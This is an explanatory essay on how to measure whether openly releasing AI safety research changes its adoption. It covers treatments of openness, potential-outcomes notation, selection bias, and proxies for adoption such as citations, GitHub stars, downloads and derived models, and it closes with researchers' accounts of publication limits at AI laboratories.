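# Measuring how open release of AI safety research changes its adoption

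## What does it mean to ask whether open release changes adoption?

AI safety research is research on how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm. Definitions vary a good deal. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), an annual survey of the field, covers technical work against large unintended effects of future systems and leaves out most work on policy and deliberate misuse. A safety technique is a procedure that somebody can carry out on or around a model. One familiar example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers. A newer one is inoculation prompting, in which developers instruct a model to misbehave mildly during training so that mild misbehaviour there does not lead to worse behaviour elsewhere.

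Large AI companies, universities, non-profit groups and government institutes all produce safety techniques. They publish them in conference proceedings, on the preprint server arXiv, on web forums and on company blogs, which makes even the public work hard to count. A reader of *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, a forum post that tallied laboratories' output, pointed out that many of Anthropic's safety posts appear only on a separate alignment site, which the tally seemed to have missed. *Still a drop in the bucket*, by ETO, a research group that tracks scientific publishing, put the number of safety-related articles between 2018 and 2023 at about 45,000, using a very broad definition. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney and Guest, 2024) found 80 relevant papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. Both counts cover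 only public work, so neither can show how much research remained unpublished.

Asking whether open release changes adoption means asking how much of a technique's use would not have happened if the laboratory that developed it had kept the work to itself or released less of it. Some users might have found the technique themselves, heard about it from a former colleague, or read a similar paper from someone else six months later, so we can't credit publication with all the use that follows it.

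The answer matters for decisions by researchers, funders and policymakers. Writing up internal work takes a laboratory researcher time, which is harder to justify if rivals would have had the method anyway. A funder has to choose between paying for new research and paying someone to clean up and post the code from old research. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a 2025 forum post that its author calls speculative in places, raises the ideas of a legal duty to publish safety research and tax breaks for companies that publish it. Neither policy would be worthwhile if publication added little adoption.

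### "Open" names several treatments

In causal inference, a treatment is whatever one wants to know the effect of, and "open release" is too vague to be one. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and organisational goals. He listed safety techniques separately because a company may be able to share a method of control without revealing much else. He judged that kind of openness "unambiguously good" as long as it does not spill over too far into the others, but this was a judgment of desirability and did not estimate how many people would adopt the techniques. His remark that openness is "a vector with multiple dimensions" is more useful for measurement. Each dimension has degrees, and even a very open laboratory could be more open, for example by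 putting webcams in its meeting rooms.

AI researchers ordinarily combine several of these dimensions when they release their work. Shevlane's *The Artefacts of Intelligence* describes a field in which researchers present a paper at a conference, often post it on arXiv too, and are expected to put the accompanying software online. The paper conveys the idea, while the software is an artefact that a stranger can download and run. For a trained model, the most exact description is the model itself, meaning its code and its weights (the numbers that training produces). Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings companies and research groups together, lists insights, data, model, code and an interface as parts that researchers can also release separately.

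Open releases also differ in timing. Partnership on AI distinguishes delayed release, where authors wait until protective measures are ready, from staged release, where weaker versions go out first. Authors can also set a date in advance or wait for an outside event, such as a rival coming close to the same result. OpenAI made staged release famous in 2019 with GPT-2, a text-generating model whose larger versions it at first held back. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) describes how a University of Washington team released Grover, a fake-news generator meant to help build defences. The team published the paper, code and dataset together, gave the larger weights to researchers who emailed for them, and opened those weights to everyone several months later. A company's review process can also delay its papers. *On closed-door AI safety research*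 cites an April 2025 Financial Times report that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" generative AI papers, a category that may not include much safety work.

A laboratory can withhold a technique from the public and still share it with competitors. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded in 2023, drafted an agreement in March 2025 under which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft share information on threats, vulnerabilities and capability advances. The forum post reports no sign that the agreement covers methods for dealing with those threats, the relevant part here. More recently, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026) relayed a statement by OpenAI's head of global affairs that the company had been working with its two main competitors on safety for several weeks. If laboratories share techniques this way,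 competitors may already have a technique that has not been made public.

An estimate therefore has to specify what the authors did and what they would otherwise have done. The table lists some of these pairs. Its last column draws partly on Shevlane and Dafoe's reasoning about who benefits from insights, code and weights.

| What the authors do | What they would otherwise do | Whose adoption could change |
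|---|---|---|
| Publish the text | Keep the work internal | Anyone who would not soon find or hear of the idea |
| Publish at once | Publish after six months | Mostly the same users, who start earlier |
| Publish a paper with code | Publish the paper alone | Groups that could not easily rebuild the code from the paper |
| Add the dataset | Publish paper and code | Groups without the means to collect similar data |
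| Add the weights | Publish everything except the weights | Groups that cannot pay for the training |
| Publish to everyone | Share privately with other laboratories | Universities, non-profits and companies outside the arrangement |

A finding about one row does not apply to another. For instance, evidence that releasing code increases adoption of an already public paper does not show what would have happened if the paper had never been published.

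### Two outcomes, of which one is visible

Statisticians write causal questions with potential outcomes, a notation usually credited to Jerzy Neyman and Donald Rubin. For a given piece of research, row of the table, measure of adoption and time horizon, Y(1) is the adoption the work gets if its authors release it, and Y(0) is the adoption it gets if they do not. The effect of release on that work is Y(1) − Y(0). Because the authors can only do one or the other, one of the two numbers, called the counterfactual, is always missing, and more data on the same work cannot supply it.

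Since individual effects are out of reach, researchers estimate averages. Let D be 1 for work that the authors released and 0 for work they withheld, and let E stand for "the average of". Two averages matter most:

- The average effect over all work is E[Y(1) − Y(0)].
- The average effect on work that was in fact released is E[Y(1) − Y(0) | D = 1], where the bar means "among works for which".

The effect of release on the techniques a laboratory releases can differ quite a lot from the average effect over all its techniques. As an invented example, suppose a laboratory finishes ten techniques, releases the six strong ones and keeps the four modest ones private. Adoption is measured as the number of other laboratories using a technique two years later. Each strong technique would reach five laboratories with release and three without, and each modest one would reach two with release and one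 without. Release then adds 2 laboratories per released technique, while the effect over all ten would average (6 × 2 + 4 × 1) / 10 = 1.6.

Now consider an analyst who sees only what happened. The released techniques reached five laboratories each and the withheld ones reached one each, so the raw difference is 4, double the true effect on the released work. The general formula shows where the surplus comes from:

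E[Y | D = 1] − E[Y | D = 0] = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | D = 1] + { E[Y(0) | D = 1] − E[Y(0) | D = 0] }

The left side is the raw comparison. The first term on the right is the effect on released work, which is 2. The term in braces is the gap that would have existed without release, 3 − 1 = 2. This gap is selection bias, and it arises because the released techniques were better to begin with. If laboratories instead keep their best techniques for themselves, perhaps for commercial reasons, the bias will be negative and the raw comparison will understate the effect of release.

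The relevant average depends on the decision. A funder looking back on a programme of open releases needs the average effect on the work it helped to release. A legislator considering a duty to publish needs the average effect on work that laboratories now withhold. In the example, that effect is only 1.

### Confounders, selection bias and mediators

Gym membership is an everyday example of selection bias. Gym members are fitter than other people, partly because fit people are more likely to join gyms. Comparing members with non-members therefore overstates how much the gym improves fitness.

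A confounder is a factor that affects both the treatment and the outcome. For example, people who carry cigarette lighters get lung cancer more often than people who don't, but only because smoking leads people to carry lighters and also causes lung cancer. In AI safety, the obvious candidate is the author's prominence. A well-known group may find it easier to prepare code for release, and other researchers would read its papers closely even without code. The analyst should therefore compare papers with and without released code by similarly prominent authors.

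Adjusting for a mediator, a step through which a treatment has its effect, hides some or all of that effect. For example, salty food makes people drink more by making them thirsty, so someone who compares only equally thirsty diners will conclude that salt makes no difference. Attention on GitHub, the site where most researchers post code, is a mediator for open release. Posting the code brings attention, and attention brings users, so an analyst who compares only projects with equal attention removes part of the effect they are trying to measure.

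Whether a factor is a confounder or a mediator often depends on timing. An author's reputation before the release is a possible confounder, while reputation gained from the release is a mediator. A citation total taken years later mixes the two.

### When the text itself stays private

For most rows of the table, one can at least imagine measuring Y(0), because papers without code exist and people cite them. But when the text itself is withheld, the paper gets almost no citations by construction, and nobody can download code that its authors never posted. Comparing citations would therefore show, correctly, that publication produces practically all of the paper's adoption, but this would reveal very little about how publication affects adoption of the technique.

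The better counterfactual is when others would have found or learned an equivalent technique. Suppose publication leads four laboratories to use a method within six months. Without it, a different group would have published something equivalent later, and the same four laboratories would have been using that by month 24. Publication therefore led each laboratory to start 18 months earlier, a total of six laboratory-years of additional use. Citations to the original paper may continue for a decade, long after its effect on practice has ended.

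Shevlane and Dafoe come closest to a theory of open release's effect on adoption. They study misuse and ask whether an attacker would have obtained a piece of knowledge even if nobody had published it, which they call counterfactual possession. The attacker might discover it independently, get it from other attackers, or read it in a later publication by someone else. They ask the same question about defenders, and that version fits safety techniques well. All three routes have counterparts among laboratories, though the evidence on them is thin.

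Shevlane and Dafoe's best-known case of independent discovery is GPT-2. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version while OpenAI was still withholding weights, but they had OpenAI's paper to work from. Shevlane and Dafoe note that many actors may be able to recreate a model from a paper, while very few outside the research community could have had the original insight, so the case is better evidence about withholding weights than about withholding ideas. Ideas can also spread through private channels. Bostrom named the movement of staff and interns as an important one, and *On closed-door AI safety research* quotes a former OpenAI employee as saying that breakthroughs tend to "diffuse around informally". Inoculation prompting may be an example of publication by others. Arb Research lists two 2025 papers with that name in the title, one by Daniel Tan and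 colleagues and one by Nevan Wichers and colleagues. If either team had not published, the idea would probably have come out through the other, unless one team had learned it from the other. We can't tell from a list of papers whether that happened.

To use published research, an adopter needs the skill and resources to apply it as well as access to it. Shevlane and Dafoe infer that publication most helps actors in a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. For safety techniques, this suggests that open release has a small effect on a leading laboratory with a large safety team, and a larger one on a mid-sized developer that can implement a published technique but would not have developed it. No measurements support this idea, but it gives a reason to expect the effect to vary by adopter, which a single average would hide.

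How long the delay would be for AI safety is an open question. In 2017, Bostrom expected safety work to be "relatively open in any case", and so to gain less than other AI research from a further push towards openness. Later accounts are mixed. The 2025 forum post quotes a former OpenAI employee, Calvin French-Owen, as writing that most of the company's safety work goes unpublished, and a current one, Leo Gao, as saying that OpenAI publishes most of its research on existential risk. They may both be right, since French-Owen was referring mainly to work on practical problems such as hate speech and prompt injection. If much safety work does go unpublished, Bostrom's reason for expecting a small effect is weaker.

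Researchers also disagree about whether rival publications belong in the calculation. Partnership on AI advises researchers to ask how likely it is that another group will make the same discovery, and how soon. Shevlane and Dafoe would leave that out of a decision to publish, because everyone can excuse a release by pointing to the next group. They want researchers to ask which decision they would like to see "rolled out across the whole field". Partnership on AI's approach is right for measuring the effect of a single release, where Y(0) has to include the rival's paper because it would have appeared anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe's is right for measuring the effect of a norm that all laboratories follow. Under a norm of secrecy the rival would withhold too, so Y(0) has to exclude its paper. In the example above, the four laboratories would then wait longer than 24 months, so adding up the effects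 of single releases would understate the effect of a field-wide change of policy.

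## How can adoption of a safety technique be measured?

Estimating Y(1) and Y(0) requires counting adoption, but nobody keeps a register of who uses which safety technique. In *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied safety benchmarks, the shared tests on which researchers compare models and defences. They found no central record of which benchmarks people actually run, so they counted citations and GitHub stars instead. Most measures of adoption from public data use similar proxies. The measures below are ordered roughly by how close they are to actual use, from page views to new models trained from a released one.

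### Views and downloads

Page views and downloads count requests for a web page or a file. They don't show that anybody read the paper or ran the code. View counts also leave out readers who got the paper from a colleague or another site, while search-engine crawlers and repeat visits inflate them.

Software downloads look closer to use, but machines make many of them. PyPI, the main public library of Python packages, logs each download and the program that made it. *Social Proof is in the Pudding* (2026), which used these logs to measure the outcome of several experiments, excludes downloads by known bots and by mirror services, which copy packages to other servers. It also compares medians rather than means, because the means are so volatile. *SpellBound* (2020), on malicious packages with misspelt names, assumes that a package with fewer than 350 downloads a week may never have had a human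 user. Most packages on PyPI and on npm, the JavaScript equivalent, fell below that level. A safety tool with 200 weekly downloads may therefore have no human users.

Download counts are easy to inflate. Swierzy et al. (2025), in *How Reliable Are FOSS Popularity Metrics?*, point to a ready-made program for raising npm download counts. They also note that a widely deployed project can have few recent downloads.

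Model weights raise the same difficulty on a larger scale. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) explains that Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, counts any request to the address that hosts a model's files as a download. An automated test that fetches a model every night would add 365 downloads a year, while a company that copies the weights once and then serves millions of customers would add one. The report nevertheless finds that downloads follow the same trends as its other usage data, which is some reassurance for large model families. For Hugging Face as a whole, *Learning From the Best* (2026) reports a rank correlation of only 0.36 between downloads and likes, where 1 means that both rank the models in the same order and 0 means no relation. In the snapshot that *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) analysed, the most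 downloaded model was a detector of explicit images. Its download count could be the same whether thousands of moderators were using it or a few services were fetching it repeatedly.

### Citations and citations per day

A citation count is the number of later papers that refer to a work. It misses companies that use a technique but publish nothing, and researchers who use it without saying where it came from. It is also open to fraud. For *Google Scholar is manipulatable* (2024), Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues posed as a fictional author and bought 50 citations from a commercial service.

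Self-citation can also inflate the count. Adoption means use by people other than the authors, so the analyst should drop citations from papers that share an author with the cited work, as Chu and colleagues do. A second count that excludes citations from the authors' laboratory is also useful, because researchers at a large laboratory can cite one another dozens of times even if no one outside it uses the technique.

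A safety paper often exists as a preprint, a workshop paper and a conference paper. If a database keeps separate records for these versions, a search for the conference paper misses citations to the preprint, and adding up the citations from every record counts some citing papers twice. If the database merges the records, the combined record may have the conference date even though researchers had already been citing the preprint for a year, so the analyst would measure the effect of release from the wrong date. An analyst can avoid these errors by counting each citing paper once and measuring from the date of the first public version.

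Citation databases draw mainly on scholarly papers, so they can miss safety work published on forums and company blogs. A post that reproduces a technique adds nothing to the technique's citation count, and a technique described only in a post may have no record at all. The analyst should treat a missing record as missing data, because entering a zero would make it look as if informal publication led to no adoption.

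Older papers have had more time to collect citations, so Chu and colleagues use "citation density", the average number of citations per day since release. They calculate GitHub stars per day in the same way. Dividing by age makes papers comparable only if they gain citations and stars at a steady rate, which they don't. *What's in a GitHub Star?* (2018) found that projects tend to gain more stars right after their public release. Suppose a project gets 300 stars in its first 30 days and 10 a month afterwards. It averages 10 stars a day over the first 30 days but only about 1.1 over the first year. Citations start slowly instead, because citing papers take months to write. Counting citations over the same period for every paper, say the first 24 months, avoids both distortions.

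### Sorting citations by function

People cite papers for many reasons, most of which don't involve adopting a technique. *Adapting Pretrained Language Models for Citation Classification via Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) sorts citations into six functions: background, comparison or contrast, motivation, future work, use and extension. Use means that the citing paper employs methods or tools introduced in the cited paper, and extension means that it develops them further. These two categories sometimes overlap. *SemanticCite* (2025), which has a similar scheme, lists adapting a technique under both "method" and "extension", so two careful readers could classify the same sentence differently.

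Take an invented safety paper that introduces a way of training models to refuse dangerous requests. Ten papers cite it:

- Five mention it in a survey of earlier work.
- One says that it inspired a different research question.
- One copies its published scores into a table of results.
- One runs its code as a baseline, in order to show that a new method does better.
- One applies the technique to a new model.
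- One modifies the technique to work in another language.

The last two count as adoption. The baseline use is debatable, because the researchers ran the technique, but only to outperform it. It should count if the question is whether release helps follow-on research, but not if the question is whether release makes deployed systems safer. The adoption count is therefore two or three, compared with ten citations.

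Sorting a million citations requires software. *Citation Classification for Behavioral Analysis of a Scientific Field* (2016) trained a classifier on 3,083 labelled citations and ran it on 21,474 papers in computational linguistics. Background citations clustered in introductions, citations of work that a paper used clustered in methods sections, and comparisons clustered in results sections. Readers would expect this pattern, which suggests that the classifier detected real differences between citations, although it doesn't show that each label was right.

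### A worked case across half a million papers

The largest application of this idea concerns foundation models, the large pretrained models that others adapt to many tasks. Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier*, wanted to know how many scientific papers used such models and how many only mentioned them. They started with 1,629 models and found 522,248 papers that cited them, with about 1.4 million citations in the text. For each citation, they gave a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, three sentences of context and asked it to choose among three options:

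1. The paper refers to the model only as background.
2. The paper uses the model without changing its weights.
3. The paper changes the weights by further training, which the researchers call customisation.

Giving the language model three sentences worked better than giving it the full text or classifying citations by their position in the paper. A paper counted as customising a model if any of its sentences showed customisation. Otherwise, it counted as using the model if any sentence showed use, and as background if none did. Both use and customisation counted as adoption.

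Under this rule, the chance of wrongly counting a paper as an adopter grows with its number of background sentences. In a hand-checked sample, the classifier mislabelled 2.8% of background sentences as use and 1.8% as customisation, or 4.6% in total. A paper with one background sentence therefore has a 4.6% chance of being wrongly counted. If errors are independent, the chance for a paper with ten is 1 − 0.954¹⁰, or about 38%.

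Trišović and colleagues corrected for this with Bayes' theorem. Among papers with n citing sentences, let F be the event that a paper is a false adopter and let "one" mean that exactly one of its sentences received an adoption label. Then:

P(F) = P(F | one) × P(one) / P(one | F)

They estimated the first term on the right by reading samples of papers with a single adoption label. The second is a count from the data. The third follows from the 4.6% error rate and is about 0.80 for a ten-sentence paper. As an invented example, suppose that 10% of ten-sentence papers have exactly one adoption label and that half of those labels are wrong. Then 0.5 × 0.1 / 0.80, or about 6%, of all ten-sentence papers are false adopters, and the analyst subtracts them.

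Over five years, counting every citing paper as an adopter overstated adoption of the pretrained model by 160%, so only about 38 in every 100 citing papers had adopted it. Using a language model without correction overstated adoption by 22% and customisation by 124%. No one has published a similar ratio for safety techniques. It could well be lower, because people use a pretrained model as a tool, while many safety papers offer an argument or a finding as well as a method.

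The study also recorded whether models were open. Since 2019, 78% of adopted models had open weights, and scientists customised the model in 40% of open-model adoptions, against 18% of closed ones. These figures are descriptive and don't isolate the effect of openness. Of all the models in the database, 48% had open weights, 8.6% were available only through a company's interface, 26% had never been released, and the rest lacked documentation. Open models therefore made up 48 / 56.6, or about 85%, of the models that outsiders could clearly use. Their 78% share of adoptions is no higher than that, although the periods don't match exactly. The open share was also falling, because use of closed models grew by 423% a year between 2020 and 2023, while use of open ones grew by 24%.

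The gap in customisation is easier to connect to openness, because anyone with a model's weights can retrain it, while users of a closed model can do so only if its owner offers retraining as a service. But some of the gap between 40% and 18% probably comes from size, because many of the closed models were very large language models, which would be expensive to retrain however their owners released them.

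### Stars, forks and dependencies

Logged-in GitHub users star a project to bookmark it or show appreciation. A fork is a copy of the project in the user's own account, often made to change it. *Evolving Collaboration, Dependencies, and Use in the Rust Open Source Software Ecosystem* (2022) treats stars as a sign of visibility and forks as a sign of code reuse, which seems about right. *What's in a GitHub Star?* warns that good marketing also attracts stars.

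GitHub stars can be bought. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) searched GitHub's records from July 2019 to December 2024 for accounts that starred one project and then became inactive, or that starred the same projects at around the same time. Most of the projects suspected of buying stars on a large scale appeared to be spreading malware. But among those still online, AI projects were the largest legitimate-looking group, and many of them accompanied academic papers. About 7% of the accounts involved also forked heavily, so fork counts aren't reliable either. The method detects suspicious patterns and can't prove that any particular project paid for stars.

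The correlation between GitHub stars and citations varies across research areas. *What Makes a Popular Academic AI Repository?* (Fan, Xia and colleagues, 2020) found rank correlations of 0.70 to 0.73 for papers from leading AI conferences in 2015 to 2017. *How do Software Engineering Researchers Use GitHub?* (Alrashedy and Binjahlan, 2023) found about 0.17 in software engineering, and Chu and colleagues found 0.47 between star density and citation density for safety benchmarks. An analyst with only one of these measures can't assume that the other would give a similar result.

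Fork counts miss people who download code without forking it and people who rebuild the method from the paper. Fan and colleagues checked a public list of 1,448 AI papers with code and found that 299 of the linked projects did not come from the papers' authors. Some were unrelated, but others were independent implementations. Fan and colleagues excluded all 299 because they were studying authors' own projects. For a study of adoption, however, independent implementations are among the best evidence available, and they are not counted in the stars or forks of the authors' projects.

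It is hard to tell from forks who uses a project. Alrashedy and Binjahlan read the profiles of people who forked the ten most-forked research projects in their sample. Most did not appear to work at universities, but the researchers could confirm only a few industry affiliations. They also found that researchers who later used a tool usually cited its paper and seldom linked to its code, so a search for links would miss most academic use.

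A software dependency is stronger evidence of adoption. When one program needs another to run, its developers normally declare this in a file, so anyone can count the public programs that depend on a given package. He et al. found 738 packages linked to projects with suspected fake-star campaigns. The median package had 380 stars, yet 70% had no other public package depending on them. Dependency counts still miss private programs, copied code and the many research projects that were never made into installable packages. Attackers can also inflate the counts, and Swierzy et al. describe a method that creates many new packages that all depend on the same target. Raw dependency counts are more useful than ready-made popularity scores such as npm's, which *On the Diversity of Software Package Popularity Metrics* (2019) describes as mixing dependents with weaker evidence such as stars, forks and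 downloads.

### Models built from a released model

When researchers release a model's weights, others can train them further (fine-tuning) and post the result. Counting these derived models is one way to measure adoption, since each shows that someone used the original. This works for safety research released as a model, such as a classifier that screens requests, but not for a training method. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) counts a model as derived only if it inherits another model's weights, so a laboratory that applies a published safety method to its own model doesn't add to the count.

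Some derived models are compressed copies of the original rather than new work. Laufer and colleagues found that one IBM language model had 18 direct descendants. Five were fine-tuned models, and the other 13 were quantised copies, which are compressed to run on cheaper hardware. Counting all 18 would overstate follow-on work more than threefold, although the compressed copies may well have helped people use the model.

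The family trees also depend on what uploaders declare. Naming the original model is optional, and *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) points out that nobody verifies the answer. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026), 29.6% of 1.92 million models had a tag naming an original model. Some of the others were trained from scratch, so the share of missing links is unknown. *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (2026) recovers some links by searching other fields when the tag is absent. Spam, by contrast, inflates the trees. Lambert and Brand dropped repackaged copies and required more than five downloads, but still saw a spike in June 2024 that they attribute mostly to spam.

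Building on a model also differs from running it. Lambert and Brand compared data on derived models with traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models. By early 2026, Meta's Llama models had disappeared from the traffic data, which cover only the ten most used open models each month, but about 11% of new derived models were still based on them.

### When release changes what can be seen

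All these measures miss some users. If they missed the same share of users for released and withheld work, comparisons between the two would survive. But release itself changes how visible the users are. Let A₁ and A₀ be true adoption with and without release, and let v₁ and v₀ be the shares of that adoption that leave a public trace. The ratio that an analyst observes is:

measured ratio = (A₁ / A₀) × (v₁ / v₀)

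Suppose ten groups would use a technique whether its authors post the code openly or email it privately. If the authors post it, six of the groups fork it or cite it. If they email it, only two mention it in print. Measured adoption is then three times as high with open release, even though the same number of groups use the technique.

Stars, forks and dependents are the extreme case. Unreleased code can't have any, so v₀ is zero and these counts can only compare released projects with one another. Citations are better because people can cite a paper whether or not its code is public, but a project page that asks users to cite the paper may still raise v₁.

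The foundation-model study has a version of this problem. Trišović and colleagues found users by following citations, so they missed users of models that were announced only in blog posts and had no paper to cite. If closed models are more often announced that way, their true share of adoption is higher than the study measured. The researchers could also read only open-access papers, so they gave those papers extra weight to represent the closed-access ones. This works if scientists who publish behind paywalls adopt each model at a similar rate to those who publish openly.

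Measurements can also undercount the use of open models. A company that downloads open weights to its own servers may leave no further record of using them, while every request to a closed model passes through its owner's computers. An analyst with access to the owner's records would see nearly all use of the closed model but little use of the open one.

The formula can still give a lower bound on the change in adoption. For example, if the measured ratio is 3 and v₁ is at most twice v₀, true adoption rose by a factor of at least 1.5. To justify a limit on v₁/v₀, the analyst can survey a sample of likely users from both groups about what they use, then check what share of the actual users in each group appear in the public data.

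### Matching the measure to the question

The best measure of adoption is the one closest to real use among those that can detect use of both released and withheld work. For comparing papers with and without code, that is usually citations, sorted by how the citing paper uses the work. Searching papers and forum posts for the technique's name can find some of the users who never cite it.

| Question | Suitable measure | Main weakness |
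|---|---|---|
| Did release bring attention? | Views, or stars in the first months | Marketing and bots; attention is not adoption |
| Did more researchers discuss the work? | Citations by outsiders over a fixed period | Most citations are background |
| Did more researchers use the technique? | Citations for use or extension, plus a search for its name | Misses unpublished use |
| Which released code do people build on most? | Dependents, then forks | Cannot compare released with withheld code |
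| Which released weights do people build on most? | Fine-tuned models, without compressed copies | Relies on what uploaders declare |

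## Why do openly released papers differ from those held back?

Even a perfect count of adoption would not make released and withheld papers comparable, because authors and companies choose what to release. Researchers who study citations met this problem with journal articles. By the early 2000s, they knew that articles anyone could read online for free received far more citations than articles behind a paywall, and some credited the gap to free access. In 2005, Kurtz, Eichhorn and colleagues, in *The Effect of Use and Access on Citations*, offered three explanations, which can all be true at once:

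1. Easier access: more people can read a free article, so more people cite it.
2. Earlier availability: authors often post a free version months before the journal publishes the article, so it has longer to collect citations.
3. Selection: authors post their most important articles, which would have attracted more citations anyway.

Niyazov, Vogel and colleagues (2016) give a broader selection explanation in *Open Access Meets Discoverability*, that prominent authors may be more likely to make their articles free, whatever the quality of each article.

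### Testing the explanations in astronomy

Kurtz and colleagues used old papers to test whether astronomers cite papers more when they are easier to get. In the late 1990s, the NASA Astrophysics Data System, a free literature database, scanned the back issues of the main astronomy journals and put them online. Those papers had been in print for years, so scanning didn't let astronomers read them earlier than other papers, and nobody picked out the best ones to scan. After the scanning, the chance that a new article would cite any given old one did not change.

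From the mid-1990s, as arXiv caught on, citation rates for papers less than a year old rose to about the level expected if each paper had come out five or six months sooner. Rates for papers between one and two years old barely changed, which fits a head start better than a lasting gain in readers. *Usage Bibliometrics* (2011) gives a similar head start, a median of four months between posting on arXiv and journal publication.

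To test whether authors were more likely to post their stronger papers, Kurtz and colleagues examined the 2,592 articles that *The Astrophysical Journal* published in 2003. Authors had posted 1,909 of them on arXiv, and those received 2.11 times as many citations as the other 683. The researchers simulated what would happen if authors chose which papers to post at random and posting caused the whole difference. In each run, they picked 683 papers at random, divided their citations by 2.11, and counted how many remained among the 200 most cited. The most common count was 16, and fewer than one in a thousand runs gave 6 or fewer. In the real data, only 6 unposted papers were in the top 200, which suggests that strong work was more likely to be posted.

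Kurtz and colleagues drew this conclusion "without implying anything about motivations". Astronomers may have kept weaker papers off arXiv, or the most citable astronomers may have been the first to use it. *Author-choice open access publishing in the biological and medical literature* (2008) favours the second explanation, noting that physicists who used arXiv tended to be more highly cited than those who did not.

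A weakness of the simulation is that it multiplies every paper's citations by the same number. If posting helps strong papers more than weak ones, few unposted papers would reach the top 200 even if authors posted at random. The review *Studies on access* (2009) lists an analysis in which free articles had 35% more citations on average, with a larger gap among highly cited articles. The review gives selection as the analysis's explanation, but the pattern also fits an effect of free access that grows with quality.

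How far the astronomy result applies to AI safety depends on what researchers release. Kurtz and colleagues suggest that easier access made no difference because anyone equipped to do astronomy could already read its journals. AI safety researchers can likewise already read papers on arXiv. But the result doesn't apply to techniques that a laboratory keeps internal, because outsiders can't read about them at all. Kurtz and colleagues also expected free papers to matter more if astronomers opened their basic data too, since that would lower the cost of doing research. Releasing code and model weights might have the same effect in AI.

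Openly released papers can also collect more citations because they are available earlier. Suppose a safety paper appears on arXiv six months before its conference, and an analyst counts citations until 24 months after the conference. The paper has had 30 months to collect them, so at a steady rate it will have 25% more than a paper that first appeared at the conference. That 25% is the effect of interest if the analyst wants to know how much a six-month delay reduces citations, but it is an error if they want to know whether free papers have more influence in the long run.

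### How a 10% effect can look like 71%

An invented example shows how large the error from selection can be. Two groups of authors, one more prominent than the other, write 100 papers each. Making a paper open raises its citations by exactly 10% in both groups, but the prominent group makes more of its papers open.

| Authors | Open papers | Citations per open paper | Closed papers | Citations per closed paper |
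|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prominent | 80 | 66 | 20 | 60 |
| Others | 40 | 22 | 60 | 20 |
| All | 120 | 51.3 | 80 | 30 |

The bottom row shows averages weighted by the number of papers. The average is (80 × 66 + 40 × 22) / 120, or 51.3, for open papers and (20 × 60 + 60 × 20) / 80, or 30, for closed papers. An analyst who sees only this row will report that openness raises citations by 71%.

The formula for selection bias given earlier splits the citation gap into two parts. If the 120 open papers had been closed, they would have averaged (80 × 60 + 40 × 20) / 120, or 46.7 citations. Openness therefore added about 4.7 citations per open paper. The other 16.7 or so, more than three quarters of the gap, come from differences in who wrote the papers.

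Comparing prominent authors only with one another, and doing the same for the rest, gives the correct 10% because the example has no other differences between open and closed papers. Real authors also know things about their work that a database doesn't record. *Author-choice open access publishing* names novelty and expected scientific impact as reasons authors might pay to make an article free, and warns that adjusting for visible differences is unlikely to account for them. Matching and regression, the usual statistical remedies, both have this problem.

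Niyazov and colleagues, whose team included staff of the paper-sharing site Academia.edu, list several more ways posted and unposted articles can differ. Most have a counterpart in AI safety. Citation rates differ between fields, and probably between interpretability and policy research. Authors who post may be better known, or they may be younger and from lesser-known institutions, in which case the comparison would understate the benefit of posting. Some kinds of document get few citations whatever their authors do, so comparing full papers that include code with short research notes that don't would overstate the benefit of releasing code. People who post in one place also tend to post in others. A group that releases its code may also give talks and write a popular summary, and a simple comparison would mistake the combined effect for the effect of the code.

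Authors can also wait to see which papers succeed before deciding what to release. In AI safety, a team might clean up and release its code only after the paper has 50 citations and many people have emailed to ask for it. Someone who compares citation totals will then attribute those 50 citations to the code release, even though they came first and helped prompt it. Niyazov and colleagues guarded against this problem by using only articles that their authors posted in the year of publication.

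### What laboratories allow their researchers to publish

At a large AI company, the author is only one of the people who decide whether to publish a paper. The clearest evidence about the others comes from former employees who gave accounts of their research there under their own names.

Nicholas Carlini, who studies attacks on machine-learning systems, spent seven years at Google. In March 2025, he wrote in *Career Update* (Carlini, 2025) that getting papers approved had become "considerably more difficult" over several years, and gave this as his reason for leaving Google DeepMind. He said he had been able to publish only because he was willing to force his way through, whatever the rules. He kept the details of his complaints private, so his post doesn't establish which papers the company stopped or why. But if publishing takes that much persistence, researchers with enough standing to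 risk an argument will publish more than their colleagues. Other people probably read those researchers' work more closely anyway. Strict approval rules would then strengthen the link between prominence and release, and a raw comparison of released and withheld papers would overstate the effect of release.

Before starting work at Anthropic, Carlini wrote that he understood the company's policy was to publish safety research, because safety shouldn't be a competitive advantage, and to keep its work on training better models private. He added that he may have received assurances that others would not get.

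Miles Brundage led a team at OpenAI on readiness for advanced AI until October 2024. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he called some limits on publishing in industry reasonable, and he had helped write OpenAI's own. But he found it hard to publish on all the topics he cared about, partly because so many people reviewed the company's output from different angles. Fortune (2024) noted that he was not the first person at OpenAI to have trouble over research they wanted to publish. Brundage worked mainly on policy, though, so his experience may not match that of someone trying to publish a new training method.

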